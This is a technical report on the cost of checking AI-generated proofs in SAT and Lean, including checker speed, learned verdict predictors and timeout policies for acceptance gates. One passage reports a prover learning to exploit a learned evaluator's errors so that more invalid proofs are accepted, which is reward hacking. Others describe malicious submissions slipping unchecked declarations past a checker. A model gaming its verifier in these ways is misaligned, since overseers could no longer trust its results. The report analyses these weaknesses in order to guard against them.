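AI is now making the solvers faster. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, had AI agents repeatedly rewrite solvers from the 2024 competition. The best rewritten solver solved 347 of the 400 problems in the 2025 competition, which the agents had not seen, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same hardware. Four versions failed the certificate checks and other correctness tests used to catch faulty rewrites. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) reports that a solver with AI-designed search rules outperformed leading solvers with carefully tuned settings.

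The effect of faster solving on the cost ratio depends on what makes it faster. If a solver makes the same deductions in less time, the certificate stays the same and the ratio falls. If it needs fewer deductions, the certificate shrinks too. Heule and Scheucher's improvements to their formula mostly had the second effect. Each conflict normally adds a clause to the certificate, and on one sample case the number of conflicts fell by a factor of 4.6 while solving time fell by a factor of 6.2.

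AI can also speed up the checker. Philipp had agents write an LRAT checker in Rust, together with a proof that it is correct. The checker matches the fastest unverified checker on one thread and beats it on eight. The extra speed comes partly from checking steps in parallel. Hints let a checker test a step before it has finished the earlier ones, as long as every step eventually passes.

Humans reviewed only the checker's specification, not its code or proof. An early version of the specification covered the decision to accept or reject a certificate but not the code that reported the decision. When a test swapped the messages for acceptance and rejection, the altered program still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

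## When does the checker slow down training and search?

The checker slows the prover down when the model generates proofs faster than the available processors can check them. Each check is small, but a training run needs hundreds of thousands of them. A SAT certificate, by contrast, takes a lot of computation to check because it is very large.

### Waiting for 1,024 verdicts

Milikic and colleagues measured the delay while training a prover with 8 billion parameters. In each training step, the model writes eight attempts at each of 128 problems, and Lean checks all 1,024. The training program then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. It scores each attempt against the other seven at the same problem, so it can't start without the verdicts.

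A training step took about 1,050 seconds. Eight H100 GPUs spent 630 seconds generating proof attempts and updating the model. The GPUs were idle for the other 420 seconds while 64 running copies of Lean checked the attempts, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof.

That comes to about 26 worker-seconds per attempt, or 7.5 core-hours per step if each worker occupies one core. At 5 cents per core-hour, the checks cost about 37 cents per step. If a GPU-hour costs $2.18, the price assumed earlier for a TPU-hour, the idle GPUs cost about $2 per step, so the delay costs more than the checking. A full run of about 170 steps sends 174,000 attempts to Lean and leaves the GPUs idle for about 160 of its 400 GPU-hours.

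Lean checks each proof for at most 60 seconds, so no single proof can hold up a batch for 420 seconds. Slow proofs cause delays mainly by occupying workers while other attempts wait in the queue. After 90 seconds, Lean had returned results for only about 43% of the attempts.

One way to speed up checking is to use more processors. Milikic and colleagues say that checking used 640 processor cores during the training of Kimina-Prover Preview, and thousands for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 prover that ran Lean throughout a parallel tree search. Milikic's team itself had a share of a university cluster. In a separate test, going from 32 to 64 workers raised the team's throughput by 15%, but going to 96 added less than 1%.

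Search programs also send Lean many attempts that fail. In *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025), a prover makes up to 64 attempts at a theorem by default, and Lean checks each one. If they all fail, the prover splits the theorem into lemmas and starts again on each. Its plan for proving that there are infinitely many primes has five lemmas, so Lean could have to check another 320 attempts.

A search doesn't need all its verdicts at once, so it can use some of the delay for other work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon system in which agents delegate lemmas to other agents. The delegating agent can use each result at its next turn while the agents that haven't finished keep working.

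### Keeping Lean loaded

The easiest way to speed up checking is to reuse a loaded copy of Mathlib instead of loading it for every check. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this saved about 10 seconds per check.

*Kimina Lean Server* (Project Numina and Kimi Team, 2025) describes a widely used program for checking proofs during training. It separates each submission's import lines from the proof, then sends the proof to a worker that has already loaded those imports. Reusing loaded imports cut the time to check 100 proofs on a ten-processor laptop from 8 minutes 14 seconds to 5 minutes 50 seconds. The server also accepts proofs in batches and spreads them over its workers. A batch of 1,000 proofs took about 20 minutes on 8 processors and just under 4 minutes on 60, so checking was 5.2 times as fast with 7.5 times as many processors.

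When a worker is reused, one submission can crash it or leave behind a definition that affects the next. AXLE, a cloud service run by the company Axiom Math, keeps Mathlib loaded but gives each request its own sandboxed process. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking the same 5,000 proofs on a machine with 8 processors. AXLE checked 2.09 proofs per second and Kimina Lean Server 2.13, so isolating the requests reduced throughput by about 2%. Starting Lean afresh for each proof reduced the rate to 1.03 per second. All three methods gave the same verdict on every proof.

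Extra workers don't help if they share the same processors. When AXLE handled 16 requests at once on that machine instead of 8, it still finished 2.09 proofs per second, but the median request took 4.68 seconds instead of 1.05. This may also be why 96 workers helped Milikic and colleagues so little, although they attribute it to the slowest checks.

EasyProver needs many machines because its hardest proofs used more than 300 agents in a single run. Its checking service, InfiniLean, runs as a group of identical copies that grows and shrinks with demand. Agents send the Lean code instead of a file's location on one machine, so any copy can check it. Ganguly and colleagues report that imports take tens of seconds in this setup, while elaboration on a worker with Mathlib already loaded takes about 0.2 seconds.

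EasyProver also uses these fast checks to save tokens. It tries several tactics on a goal in parallel and returns only one that works. In one example, the agent reads about 30 tokens instead of about 30,000 from all the attempts.

### Why published times per proof differ so much

Some papers report how long a typical request takes. Others divide the time a whole batch takes by the number of proofs, which gives a smaller figure as more workers share the batch. Multiplying that figure by the number of workers gives worker-seconds per proof, which include idle time, as thread-hours do.

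| Test | Time per proof | Worker-seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniLean, Mathlib already loaded | About 0.2 s | Not reported |
| AXLE, 8 workers | 1.05 s (median) | 3.8 |
| Kimina Lean Server in AXLE's test, 8 workers | 0.75 s (median) | 3.8 |
| *Kimina Lean Server*, 60 processors | 0.23 s (batch time ÷ proofs) | 14 |
| Milikic and colleagues, published proofs, 64 workers | 0.18 s (batch time ÷ proofs) | 11 |
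| Milikic and colleagues, training, 64 workers | 0.41 s (batch time ÷ proofs) | 26 |
| Milikic and colleagues, benchmark attempts, 64 workers | 1.20 s (batch time ÷ proofs) | 77 |

Half of AXLE's requests finish within 1.05 seconds, but a tenth take about 6 seconds or more. These slow requests raise the average time to nearly four times the median.

The proofs also differ. AXLE's test used competition proofs, 94% of which compiled, whereas the figure of 77 worker-seconds comes from mostly invalid attempts by three AI provers. Milikic and colleagues' Lean pipeline is probably not the cause, since it was only slightly slower than Kimina Lean Server when both checked the same 10,000 published proofs. Timeouts don't explain much either, since the few attempts that reached the 180-second limit took just over 1% of the worker time. The rest must come from slow checks that finished, workers competing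 for processors, or idle workers.

Checking time also depends on software and hardware. Kimina Lean Server used 10 to 14 processor-seconds per proof in its developers' test but only 3.8 in AXLE's, on what seem to be similar proofs. AXLE's test was more recent, so a newer version of Lean and faster processors may account for much of the difference.

The earlier estimates of cost ratios for competition proofs assumed that a check takes 1 to 60 seconds on one core. All but one of the averages in this table fall within that range.

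### Predicting the verdict

Milikic and colleagues tried to shorten the wait for Lean by training language models to predict the results of its checks. The training data consisted of 4.84 million Lean programs, about 45% of them valid, with Lean's result for each.

The evaluator has two stages. An 8-billion-parameter model reads an attempt and outputs "true" or "false". If the output is "true", a 4-billion-parameter model copies out the proof, inserting the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The evaluator accepts the attempt only if neither model predicts a failure.

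The evaluator agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 attempts by three public provers. It accepted 97.4% of the valid attempts and, as these two figures imply, about 19% of the invalid ones. One H100 processed 3.48 attempts per second, 4.2 times as many as Lean with 64 workers.

At 5 cents per core-hour, 64 cores cost $3.20 an hour, so the evaluator is cheaper per attempt if an H100 costs less than about $13 an hour. But the advantage depends on which proofs are checked. On the 10,000 published proofs, Lean's 64 workers finished about 5.6 proofs per second, faster than the evaluator did on the benchmark.

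In training, Lean and the evaluator work on the same batch at the same time. The evaluator runs on GPUs that would otherwise be idle and finishes after about 90 seconds. The training program keeps the verdicts Lean has returned by then, uses the evaluator's predictions for the remaining attempts, and cancels their checks. This cuts the step from 1,050 seconds to 720, or by about 31%.

The last two columns of the table give the share of 488 miniF2F problems that the prover solved after one training run of each kind. Lean checked every final proof.

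| Source of verdicts in training | Time per step | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 s | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean and evaluator | 720 s | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 s | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Evaluator alone | Not reported | 59.0% | 70.7% |

The combination did about as well as Lean alone, and a repeat with a different random seed gave similar results. Shortening Lean's limit to 13 seconds saved the same amount of time but produced a weaker prover. (Kim and Yun also got their worst results with the shortest limit they tried, 5 seconds.)

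A short time limit harms training because some correct proofs then get no reward, even when the limit is 60 seconds. Milikic and colleagues took 870 attempts that had timed out and gave Lean up to 600 seconds for each. Lean finished checking 797 of them, and 463 of those (58.1%) were valid. The evaluator had accepted 80% of these valid proofs, so its predictions can restore many of the missing rewards.

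Training the evaluator's two models used 728 GPU-hours, and it saves about 130 per run of the prover, so it would take about six runs to recover the GPU time. Lean also had to check all 4.84 million programs in the training data, which at 11 to 77 worker-seconds each would take roughly 15,000 to 100,000 worker-hours. A laboratory that already has hundreds of spare processors would probably gain less from an evaluator, as Milikic and colleagues acknowledge.

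### Ranking candidates and approving them

The evaluator also helps decide which attempts Lean should check first. Milikic and colleagues tested this on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. Each problem had about 27 attempts, and 9% of all attempts were valid. Among the problems with at least one valid attempt, checking only the evaluator's first choice found a valid proof 57.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a random choice. With two checks per problem, the figures were 72.3% and 63.2%. With eight checks, the difference was about two percentage points.

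A bad ranking wastes some checks, but it can't cause a false proof to be accepted as long as Lean makes the final check. If the evaluator made that check instead, nothing would catch its mistakes. For instance, one attempt to prove that the elements *x* and *g*⁻¹*xg* of a group have the same order relied on a lemma called `orderOf_conj`. Lean rejected the lemma as an unknown name, but the model that predicts error messages predicted that the proof was valid.

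A prover can also learn to exploit such mistakes. Early in training, the evaluator accepted 17.8% of the invalid attempts. After 250 steps it accepted 28.9%, although the evaluator had not changed and over 40% of the verdicts still came from Lean. A much smaller evaluator ended up accepting 99.6% of invalid attempts, and the prover trained with it became worse than it was before training.

When most submitted proofs are wrong, an evaluator with even a modest error rate can accept more invalid proofs than valid ones. In a sample of 1,000 requests to AXLE's proof checker, only 58 proofs passed. If the evaluator had made errors on this sample at the same rates as on the benchmark, it would have accepted about 56 valid proofs and 177 invalid ones.

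AXLE's proof checker is far more reliable, because it runs Lean and compares the theorem's statement and axioms with what the user asked for. It saves time by assuming that Lean's kernel has already checked every declaration. A malicious submission can exploit this assumption by using Lean's programming features to insert an unchecked declaration. SafeVerify and `comparator` guard against this with an extra kernel check, but they also reload the imports for every request. Xin and colleagues ran all three on the 1,000 requests, with a limit of ten minutes each.

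| Checker | Median time | Average time | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 s | 9.2 s | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 37 s | 99.9% |
| `comparator` | 95.7 s | 151 s | 93.8% |

AXLE and `comparator` agreed on all 938 requests that `comparator` finished. AXLE's checker therefore seems good enough for search, where nobody is deliberately attacking it.

A prover can use quick checks during its search and leave the strict check for a proof that somebody wants to release. EasyProver uses InfiniLean during the search and `comparator` at the end. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which checks during the search may leave parts of a proof unfinished but the completed proof always gets a fresh check. The final check can be quick even for a fairly large project. In *A Domain-Specific Harness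 for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), it took 155 seconds for 7,384 lines of Lean.

For the AXLE sample of 1,000 requests, running `comparator` on every request took about 42 hours of checking time, while running AXLE's checker took about 2.6 hours. If the 58 proofs that passed took an average amount of time, running `comparator` on those alone would add about 2.4 hours, nearly as long as running AXLE's checker on the whole sample.

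## What happens when a proof is too slow to check?

When a check exceeds a limit on time, memory or computation, it stops without determining whether the proof is valid. The proof may still be valid, but a system that requires checked proofs can't safely release it. The valid proofs withheld this way depend on what the limit measures and which program does the checking.

### What the limits count

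Lean's own budget is the heartbeat limit. Dorais (2021), in *Heartbeats*, asked what a heartbeat is, and de Moura replied that it is a thousand allocations of small objects. The usual limit is 200,000 heartbeats, or 200 million allocations. Lean resets the count before each command, such as a definition or a theorem, so splitting a long proof into lemmas gives each lemma its own budget. Authors can also change the limit for a single theorem:

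```lean
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in
theorem add_nothing (x : ℝ) : x + 0 = x := by
  simp
```

This doubles the heartbeat limit for a theorem that needs very few heartbeats. Setting the number to 0 removes the limit. Type-class search has a separate limit.

| Limit | What it counts | Default | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Thousands of small allocations | 200,000 per command | Elaboration and the kernel |
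| Recursion depth | Calls nested inside one another | 512 | Elaboration |
| Memory | Memory in use | Whoever runs the check usually chooses | All stages |
| Wall-clock time | Seconds elapsed | Whoever runs the check chooses | Everything the clock runs for, often including the import of Mathlib |

The kernel has its own error for recursion that goes too deep. Each nested call uses stack space, and the default stack size is 1 GB per thread, according to Lean's release notes.

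Heartbeats are a poor measure of memory use. De Moura gave the example of a program that allocates and frees small objects in a loop, which uses many heartbeats but little memory. A program that allocates a few large arrays uses few heartbeats but a lot of memory. A gate therefore needs a memory limit as well.

### Does the kernel obey the heartbeat limit?

In an ordinary build, a heartbeat limit applies to the kernel's check, according to Lean's documentation. Lean's reference pages show that `addDeclCore`, the function that passes a new declaration to the kernel, takes this limit as an input. An older version of the code uses the user's `maxHeartbeats` setting as the limit. The kernel errors in Lean's *Note [Environment Branches]* include one for a deterministic timeout, which is Lean's name for running out of heartbeats, and one for excessive memory. A program that calls the kernel directly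 can choose a different limit or cancel the check after a set number of seconds.

A proof can stay within its heartbeat limit and still be slow in the kernel. Buzzard (2024), in *slow typechecking*, described proofs whose tactics ran fairly quickly, after which the kernel spent 10.7 seconds on one declaration and 27.6 on another. Floris van Doorn suspected a "heavy rfl", a step that requires the kernel to do a long comparison to confirm that two expressions are the same. Eric Wieser guessed that the kernel was slower because it ignores the labels library authors use to control when the elaborator unfolds definitions, and so may unfold far more. Introducing an auxiliary definition for one part of the construction essentially solved the problem. Finding the right part takes some trial and error, because Lean's profiler shows how long the kernel took but not what it was doing.

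Lean can also skip the kernel check, which its documentation describes as a temporary workaround for slow proofs. Skipping the check can let invalid proofs through, so a system that screens submitted proofs has to run the kernel itself, regardless of the submitted file's settings.

### How limits affect scores

Prover developers choose very different limits, ranging from 5 seconds to ten minutes in the previous section. Qian (2024), in *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, gave a proof-search program 51,200 heartbeats, about a quarter of Lean's default, for each of several thousand test cases.

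There is little direct evidence on how much a different limit would change a benchmark score. In the clearest result, cutting the limit from 60 to 13 seconds during training lowered the prover's single-attempt score by 2.6 percentage points. A longer limit would probably have little effect on finished attempts. Only 0.5% of the attempts that Milikic and colleagues collected reached the limit of 180 seconds per command, so a longer limit would raise the share of valid attempts by at most half a percentage point. The share of problems solved could rise by more if the slow attempts came from problems with no other valid proof.

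Time limits in seconds also make scores depend on the machine. AXLE's median request took 1.05 seconds normally but 4.68 seconds when too many requests shared the processors, so a three-second limit would have stopped fewer than half of the requests in the first case and more than half in the second.

Heartbeat limits avoid this problem but can give different results when Lean or its library changes. In Lean 4.13, Qian's program caught each timeout and went on to the next case, but in Lean 4.14 the same code stopped with an error. Lean's release notes describe another problem, since fixed, with the command `try`, which runs a tactic and continues if it fails. `try` could also hide a heartbeat error raised by the simplifier. The proof then continued as if the simplifier had failed in the ordinary way, so changing the limit could change the steps that followed.

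In Mathlib, an edit to one file can push a proof in a distant file over its heartbeat limit. Morrison (2023), in *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, therefore recommends the smallest sufficient limit of the form 2ᵏ × 200,000. A proof that needs 410,000 heartbeats would get a limit of 800,000, which leaves room for later changes.

### How a small proof becomes slow

A proof can be slow to check because the checker unfolds definitions in a bad order. Suppose `count` is a function that takes about *k*² steps to evaluate at *k*, and a checker has to confirm that `count 1000` equals `count (999 + 1)`. If it compares the two inputs first, it needs about 1,000 steps when numbers are built up one unit at a time, and since the inputs are equal, the results are too. If it unfolds `count` on both sides instead, it needs on the order of a million steps. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"*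 uses this example, which comes from a 2026 paper by Courant and Leroy.

Comparing the inputs first can be slower than unfolding the function. If a function ignores its input, unfolding it gives the answer at once, while comparing two complicated inputs could take a long time. Checkers and the elaborator have to choose which to try first without knowing which will be faster. *How to interpret output of diagnostics?* (aprilgrimoire, 2024) describes a proof that ran out of heartbeats at a limit of 500,000. Lean's diagnostics showed that a single definition had been unfolded 130,502 times.

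Repeated subterms can also make a proof slow to check. Let *t*₁ be the pair (*t*₀, *t*₀), *t*₂ the pair (*t*₁, *t*₁), and so on up to *t*₃₀. An export file stores each term once, so it needs only about 30 entries. But a checker that doesn't store the type of each term processes both halves of every pair separately, and visits *t*₀ more than a billion times instead of once. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/app-lam"* combines this kind of repetition with nested functions, and three checkers exceed its 70-second limit.

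The third cause is nested substitution, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/let-ladder"* isolates. In Lean, `let a := 0` gives the name `a` to the value 0. The test nests many of these, with an addition after each one and a sum at the end that uses every name. With three names it looks like this:

```lean
def ladder : Nat :=
  let a := 0; a + (let b := 0; b + (let c := 0; c + (a + (b + (c + 0)))))
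```

One way to process `let a := 0` is to go through everything after it and replace `a` with 0. That part of the expression contains six additions. Replacing `b` then means going through five additions, and replacing `c` four, for a total of 15. With *n* names, the total is

(2*n*) + (2*n* − 1) + … + (*n* + 1) = (3*n*² + *n*) / 2

The real test has 2,000 names, so a checker that goes through the whole remaining expression each time it replaces a name visits about six million additions. A checker can instead record that `a` is 0 and look up the value wherever `a` appears. It then visits each of the 2*n* additions once, or 4,000 in all, which is 1,500 times fewer. The additions between the `let`s matter because, without them, a checker could replace several adjacent names in one pass.

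The official kernel takes 1.01 seconds of arena time on this test and uses 330 MB of memory, while nano-lean takes 2.75 milliseconds and uses 51 MB. A newer development version of the official kernel takes less than half as long as the current one. If the current kernel's time grows with the square of the number of names, it would reach the test's 40-second limit at about 12,600 names. If nano-lean's time grows in proportion to the number of names, it would take less than 20 milliseconds on the same file.

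### Slow proofs and slow checkers

The arena's performance tests show how much the choice of checker affects checking time. This table gives the times for the official kernel and three of the checkers described earlier.

| Test | Size | Official kernel | nanoda | con-leche | nano-lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `let-ladder` | 458 KB | 1.01 s | 0.70 s | 0.48 s | 0.003 s |
| `app-lam` | 1.2 MB | 4.9 s | 4.3 s | 4.0 s | 0.007 s |
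| `proj-applied-struct` | 111 KB | 14.0 s | 12.7 s | 14.4 s | 0.001 s |
| `magma-list-deep-n36` | 1.2 MB | 35.5 s | 38 s | 31 s | 0.43 s |
| `let-fold` | 317 KB | 0.06 s | 1.9 s | 1.5 s | 0.003 s |

In Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel takes 14 seconds to check `proj-applied-struct`, more than 11,000 times as long as nano-lean. Both accept the same file, so the proof evidently doesn't require that much work. On `let-fold`, the official kernel is faster, and nanoda takes 31 times as long. On `app-lam`, nanoda takes 4.3 seconds, while nanobruijn, which is based on it, takes about 0.03. That fits nanobruijn's design, which avoids a lot of substitution.

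Memory use can grow as suddenly as checking time. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, the official kernel needs 0.69 GB for the test `magma-list-deep-n21` and 7.8 GB for `magma-list-deep-n36`, though the files are about the same size. With a 4 GB memory limit, the kernel could check only the first.

These tests are artificial, and the smallest ones exaggerate some differences because the official kernel takes about 0.03 seconds to start, even on a trivial file.

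Only the five modules mentioned earlier, out of 175,187 in the Riemann proof, timed out by hitting lean4lean's default step limit, or about one in 35,000. All five contained calculations that used `decide +kernel`, and they passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Lean's own kernel had accepted every module. But a proof is complete only if all its modules pass, so an acceptance check that used lean4lean with its default limit and rejected on timeout would have rejected the whole proof. If timeouts were independent and equally frequent in other projects, a project with 1,000 modules would have about a 3% chance of at least one.

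A step limit might also explain why lean4lean rejects seven valid proofs in the arena, although the arena doesn't report a reason. They include the Navier–Stokes export and `proj-applied-struct`, and at least five of the seven each take the official kernel more than two seconds to check.

### What should a gate do after a timeout?

Rejecting on timeout never admits a false proof, because the gate still releases only what the checker accepts. It does lose valid proofs, though. In a longer recheck of timed-out training proofs, more than half of those that finished were valid. The gate should at least record timeouts separately from rejections, since only a rejection is evidence that something is wrong with the proof. Lean Kernel Arena does this with exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they stop. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"*, 1 means the proof is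 invalid and 2 means the checker declined to process it.

The simplest remedy is a longer time limit, which is usually worth the money for expensive proofs. At 5 cents per core-hour, extending the limit from one minute to one hour costs at most 5 cents per submission. If a valid proof is worth the $8 an agent spent finding it, the longer limit pays for itself when at least 0.6% of the timed-out proofs turn out to be valid within the hour. But a hostile producer can submit proofs that use the full hour every time. A thousand of them would cost the gate $50 and, on ten cores, delay everyone else's proofs by about four days.

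Retrying with a larger limit keeps the normal case fast. If the gate doubles the limit after every timeout and each retry starts from the beginning, a check that exceeds the first limit takes less than three times as long in total as the successful run alone, because the failed runs add less than twice that run's time. For example, a check that needs 130 seconds fails at limits of 60 and 120 seconds and then succeeds, for a total of 310 seconds. Repeating a check with the same heartbeat limit is pointless because it will normally stop at the same place, but repeating one with the same limit in seconds can help if the machine was busy the first time.

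Mathlib used a version of this method in 2022, when Lean 3 sometimes timed out while saving compiled files. Volunteers raised the heartbeat limit for the second of two runs so that it could save the files, as mathlib's *chore(.github/workflows): increase olean generation timeout* describes. The first run kept the old limit, so it still reported every slow proof.

A second checker can help when the first is slow because of how it works. But if the gate releases a proof when either checker accepts it, a producer needs to find a bug in only one of them to get an invalid proof through. If both must accept, the slower one can still delay a valid proof. The second checker also has to work differently from the first. On `proj-applied-struct`, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all take between 10 and 15 seconds, so adding them to the official kernel would not get the proof through a five-second limit.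 It is safer to use a fast checker such as nano-lean to decide which timed-out proofs should get more time. The gate can then give the official kernel a much longer limit on proofs the fast checker accepts, and still release them only if the kernel accepts them too.

The gate can also send the proof back for a version that is faster to check. The producer might introduce an auxiliary definition, as in Buzzard's case, or split a long calculation into separate theorems. This option takes the least work at the gate and speeds up every later check, but the producer has to search more, possibly without knowing which step was slow.

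To avoid that, the producer can test the proof against the gate's limit before submitting it. This works best if the gate specifies the checker's version and states the limit in a unit that doesn't depend on machine speed. Heartbeats, which count memory allocations, are suitable for Lean's own kernel, but a checker written in Rust doesn't make the same allocations. An instruction count, like the arena's, works for any checker, though each checker needs its own limit.

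## Does the choice of proof assistant change the cost of checking?

The choice of proof assistant changes checking time, but by less than the raw times suggest. One program checks Metamath's main library in about half a second. Lean's official kernel takes about half an hour to check Mathlib, and Rocq (formerly Coq) takes 21 hours to check a library translated from HOL Light. These times measure different work because the systems store different things. Even within Metamath, the slowest of six common checkers takes 26 times as long as the fastest.

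### One equation in Metamath and Lean

Metamath is a proof system that never skips a step. Its main library, a single file called set.mm, derives mathematics from the axioms of set theory. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 in the style of set.mm looks like this:

```
 1.  2 = 1 + 1                     definition of 2
 2.  2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1)           from 1
 3.  4 = 3 + 1                     definition of 4
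 4.  3 = 2 + 1                     definition of 3
 5.  3 + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1           from 4
 6.  2 is a complex number         earlier theorem
 7.  1 is a complex number         axiom
 8.  (2 + 1) + 1 = 2 + (1 + 1)     from 6 and 7, by associativity
 9.  4 = 2 + (1 + 1)               from 3, 5 and 8
10.  2 + 2 = 4                     from 2 and 9
```

Step 8 uses the library theorem that (*A* + *B*) + *C* = *A* + (*B* + *C*) for complex numbers. The proof supplies 2, 1 and 1 as the values of *A*, *B* and *C*. The checker substitutes them and confirms that steps 6 and 7 provide the assumptions the theorem needs. Carneiro (2019) explains in *Metamath Zero* that substitution is essentially the whole algorithm, apart from a test that certain variables stay distinct.

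In Lean, the same equation takes one line:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

As in the earlier example of `2 + 3 = 5`, the kernel can compute the sum because Lean treats the numerals as natural numbers. For real numbers, Lean users normally call a tactic that generates explicit steps, so Lean proofs contain both kernel computation and explicit steps.

The difference matters more for long calculations. Suppose a proof adds up the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time. In Metamath it needs at least a million steps, so the file is large, but its size gives a good idea of the checking time. In Lean the proof can be one line, and the kernel then has to do a million additions that the file's size gives no hint of. (In both systems it is better to prove the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 first.)

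Lean users sometimes move towards the Metamath style to limit the kernel's memory use. *The Four-Qubit Hyperbolic Quadric Has Contextuality Degree 315* (2026), which proves a result in quantum theory, splits its calculation into 191 separate kernel checks so that the proof fits on a laptop. The two files containing most of these checks take just under six minutes.

### Half a second for 45,000 proofs

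In June 2025, David Wheeler counted 45,488 proofs and 1,401 definitions in Metamath's set.mm file, in reply to Huch (*Size of Metamath/set.mm*, 2025). A few months later, Bartlett (*metamath-docker and profiling checkmm.cpp*, 2025) timed six programs that check the whole file. The fastest, metamath-knife, took 0.57 seconds. Metamath's reference program took 3.3 seconds, and a checker written in Python took 14.9 seconds.

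Metamath Zero, Carneiro's redesign of Metamath, is even faster. It checked a translation of an earlier version of set.mm, with over 34,000 proofs, in 0.195 seconds on one thread of a 3.9 GHz Intel i7. That is less than 6 microseconds per proof. The fastest Metamath checker of the time took 0.93 seconds on the same type of processor.

Metamath Zero gets this speed by putting more information into the proof file. The file specifies exactly which expression to build and which theorem to apply at each step, so the checker never has to search. The checker also builds each expression only once and afterwards refers to it by its location in memory, so it can test whether two expressions are equal by comparing their locations, however long the expressions are. The nested pairs in the previous section would therefore cause no trouble.

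In Metamath Zero, checking time is almost proportional to the length of the proof, unless the proof repeatedly applies a theorem with an enormous statement, which the checker has to go through every time. Carneiro considers this case unrealistic in practice. A time limit based on file size would therefore work reasonably well for Metamath Zero, though it isn't safe for Lean.

In the original Metamath, a new definition is simply a new axiom, which is a weakness when the author of a proof might be dishonest. In 2019, only one of 17 checkers tested whether definitions were harmless. Metamath Zero instead puts the axioms and the theorem to be proved in a separate file for people to read, and the proof file can add definitions and lemmas but no axioms. Carneiro designed this with machine-learned proofs gigabytes long in mind. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes a Metamath Zero checker small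 enough that it runs in a web browser.

### Systems that normally keep no proof

HOL Light, the proof assistant used for most of the Kepler proof, normally doesn't save the steps of a proof. Its kernel is a small set of functions, one for each basic rule, and only these functions can create an object of the type "theorem". A script's tactics call these functions to produce a theorem. To check the theorem again, someone has to rerun the script, including any searching that its tactics do.

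*Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) translates two HOL Light libraries into Rocq. HOL Light checks its base library in 70 seconds. The translated proofs take up 1 GB, and Rocq checks them in 10 minutes. The other library, Multivariate, has more than 20,000 theorems, mostly in analysis and topology. HOL Light took two and a half hours to check and record its proofs, and the record filled 135 GB, or nearly 7 MB per theorem. The Rocq version takes up 91 GB and took 21 hours to check on a machine with 32 threads. That is at most 672 thread-hours, or about $34 at the earlier price.

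The record is so large because each of HOL Light's rules does very little. It takes explicit steps even to rename a variable inside a formula, or to replace "the function that adds 1, applied to 2" with "2 + 1". Rocq and Lean treat those last two as the same expression.

Adding rules to the kernel reduces the number of steps in a proof. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) tested an extended version of HOL Light's kernel on the standard library. The researchers translated the proofs for Dedukti, a checker that accepts proofs from many systems. The extension made the compressed files 35% smaller and cut checking time from 30.8 to 19.1 seconds. The drawback is that people have to trust a larger kernel.

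Isabelle, the other system used for the Kepler proof, also discards its proofs unless the user asks for a record. According to *Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries* (2020), its records are likely to be larger than Rocq's because calculations that Rocq does inside its kernel become explicit chains of equations. Isabelle users also rely heavily on automation, which can produce long, roundabout proofs. *Making Isabelle Content Accessible in Knowledge Representation Formats* (2020) reports hundreds of megabytes of proof terms from parts of Isabelle's main theory alone. According to that paper, checking time should grow in proportion to proof size, but large proofs could exhaust a simple checker's memory.

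The time needed to check a proof depends heavily on how the checker is written. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) reports that a formally verified checker for Isabelle took 45 seconds for 4,500 lines of first-order logic but 26 minutes for 10,000 lines of higher-order logic, about 16 times as long per line. Much of the time went into looking up constants and types in plain lists, which get slower to search with every new definition. The checker also stored each copy of a repeated expression separately. A better program could avoid both problems.

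### Rocq's separate checker

Rocq works much like Lean. It compiles each script into a file that contains the finished proof terms, and its kernel can perform computations. The Rocq Prover manual page *coq commands* describes a separate program, `rocqchk`, that rechecks compiled libraries.

The separate checker can be much slower than the compiler that produced the files. In one example from an older version, compiling a proof that 1002²⁰¹ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17 took 0.35 seconds, while rechecking it took 6.4 seconds because the checker lacked the compiler's fast evaluation method. One user's project of about 50,000 lines compiled in half an hour, but the checker was still running after 24 hours. The time needed to check a proof that relies on computation can therefore differ greatly between two programs for the same system, as it can between Lean's various kernels.

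### Sizes and times

Rocq has no single collection that represents it as Mathlib represents Lean, so the table uses the translated HOL Light library for Rocq. The Isabelle row covers the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of developments that Eberl describes in *The Archive of Formal Proofs*.

| Library | Size | Stored proofs | Time for a full check | Program and hardware | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
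| set.mm (Metamath) | 45,488 proofs | All steps, in the source file | 0.57 seconds | metamath-knife; processor not stated | 2025 |
| set.mm (Metamath Zero) | Over 34,000 proofs | All steps; source file was 34 MB | 0.195 seconds | Metamath Zero's checker; one thread, 3.9 GHz Intel i7 | 2019 |
| Multivariate (HOL Light) | Over 20,000 theorems | Normally none; 135 GB if recorded | 2.5 hours, including recording | HOL Light; Intel i9-13950HX | 2026 |
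| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | 300,000 lemmas | Normally none | 45 minutes, without the slowest entries | Isabelle; eight machines | 2025 |
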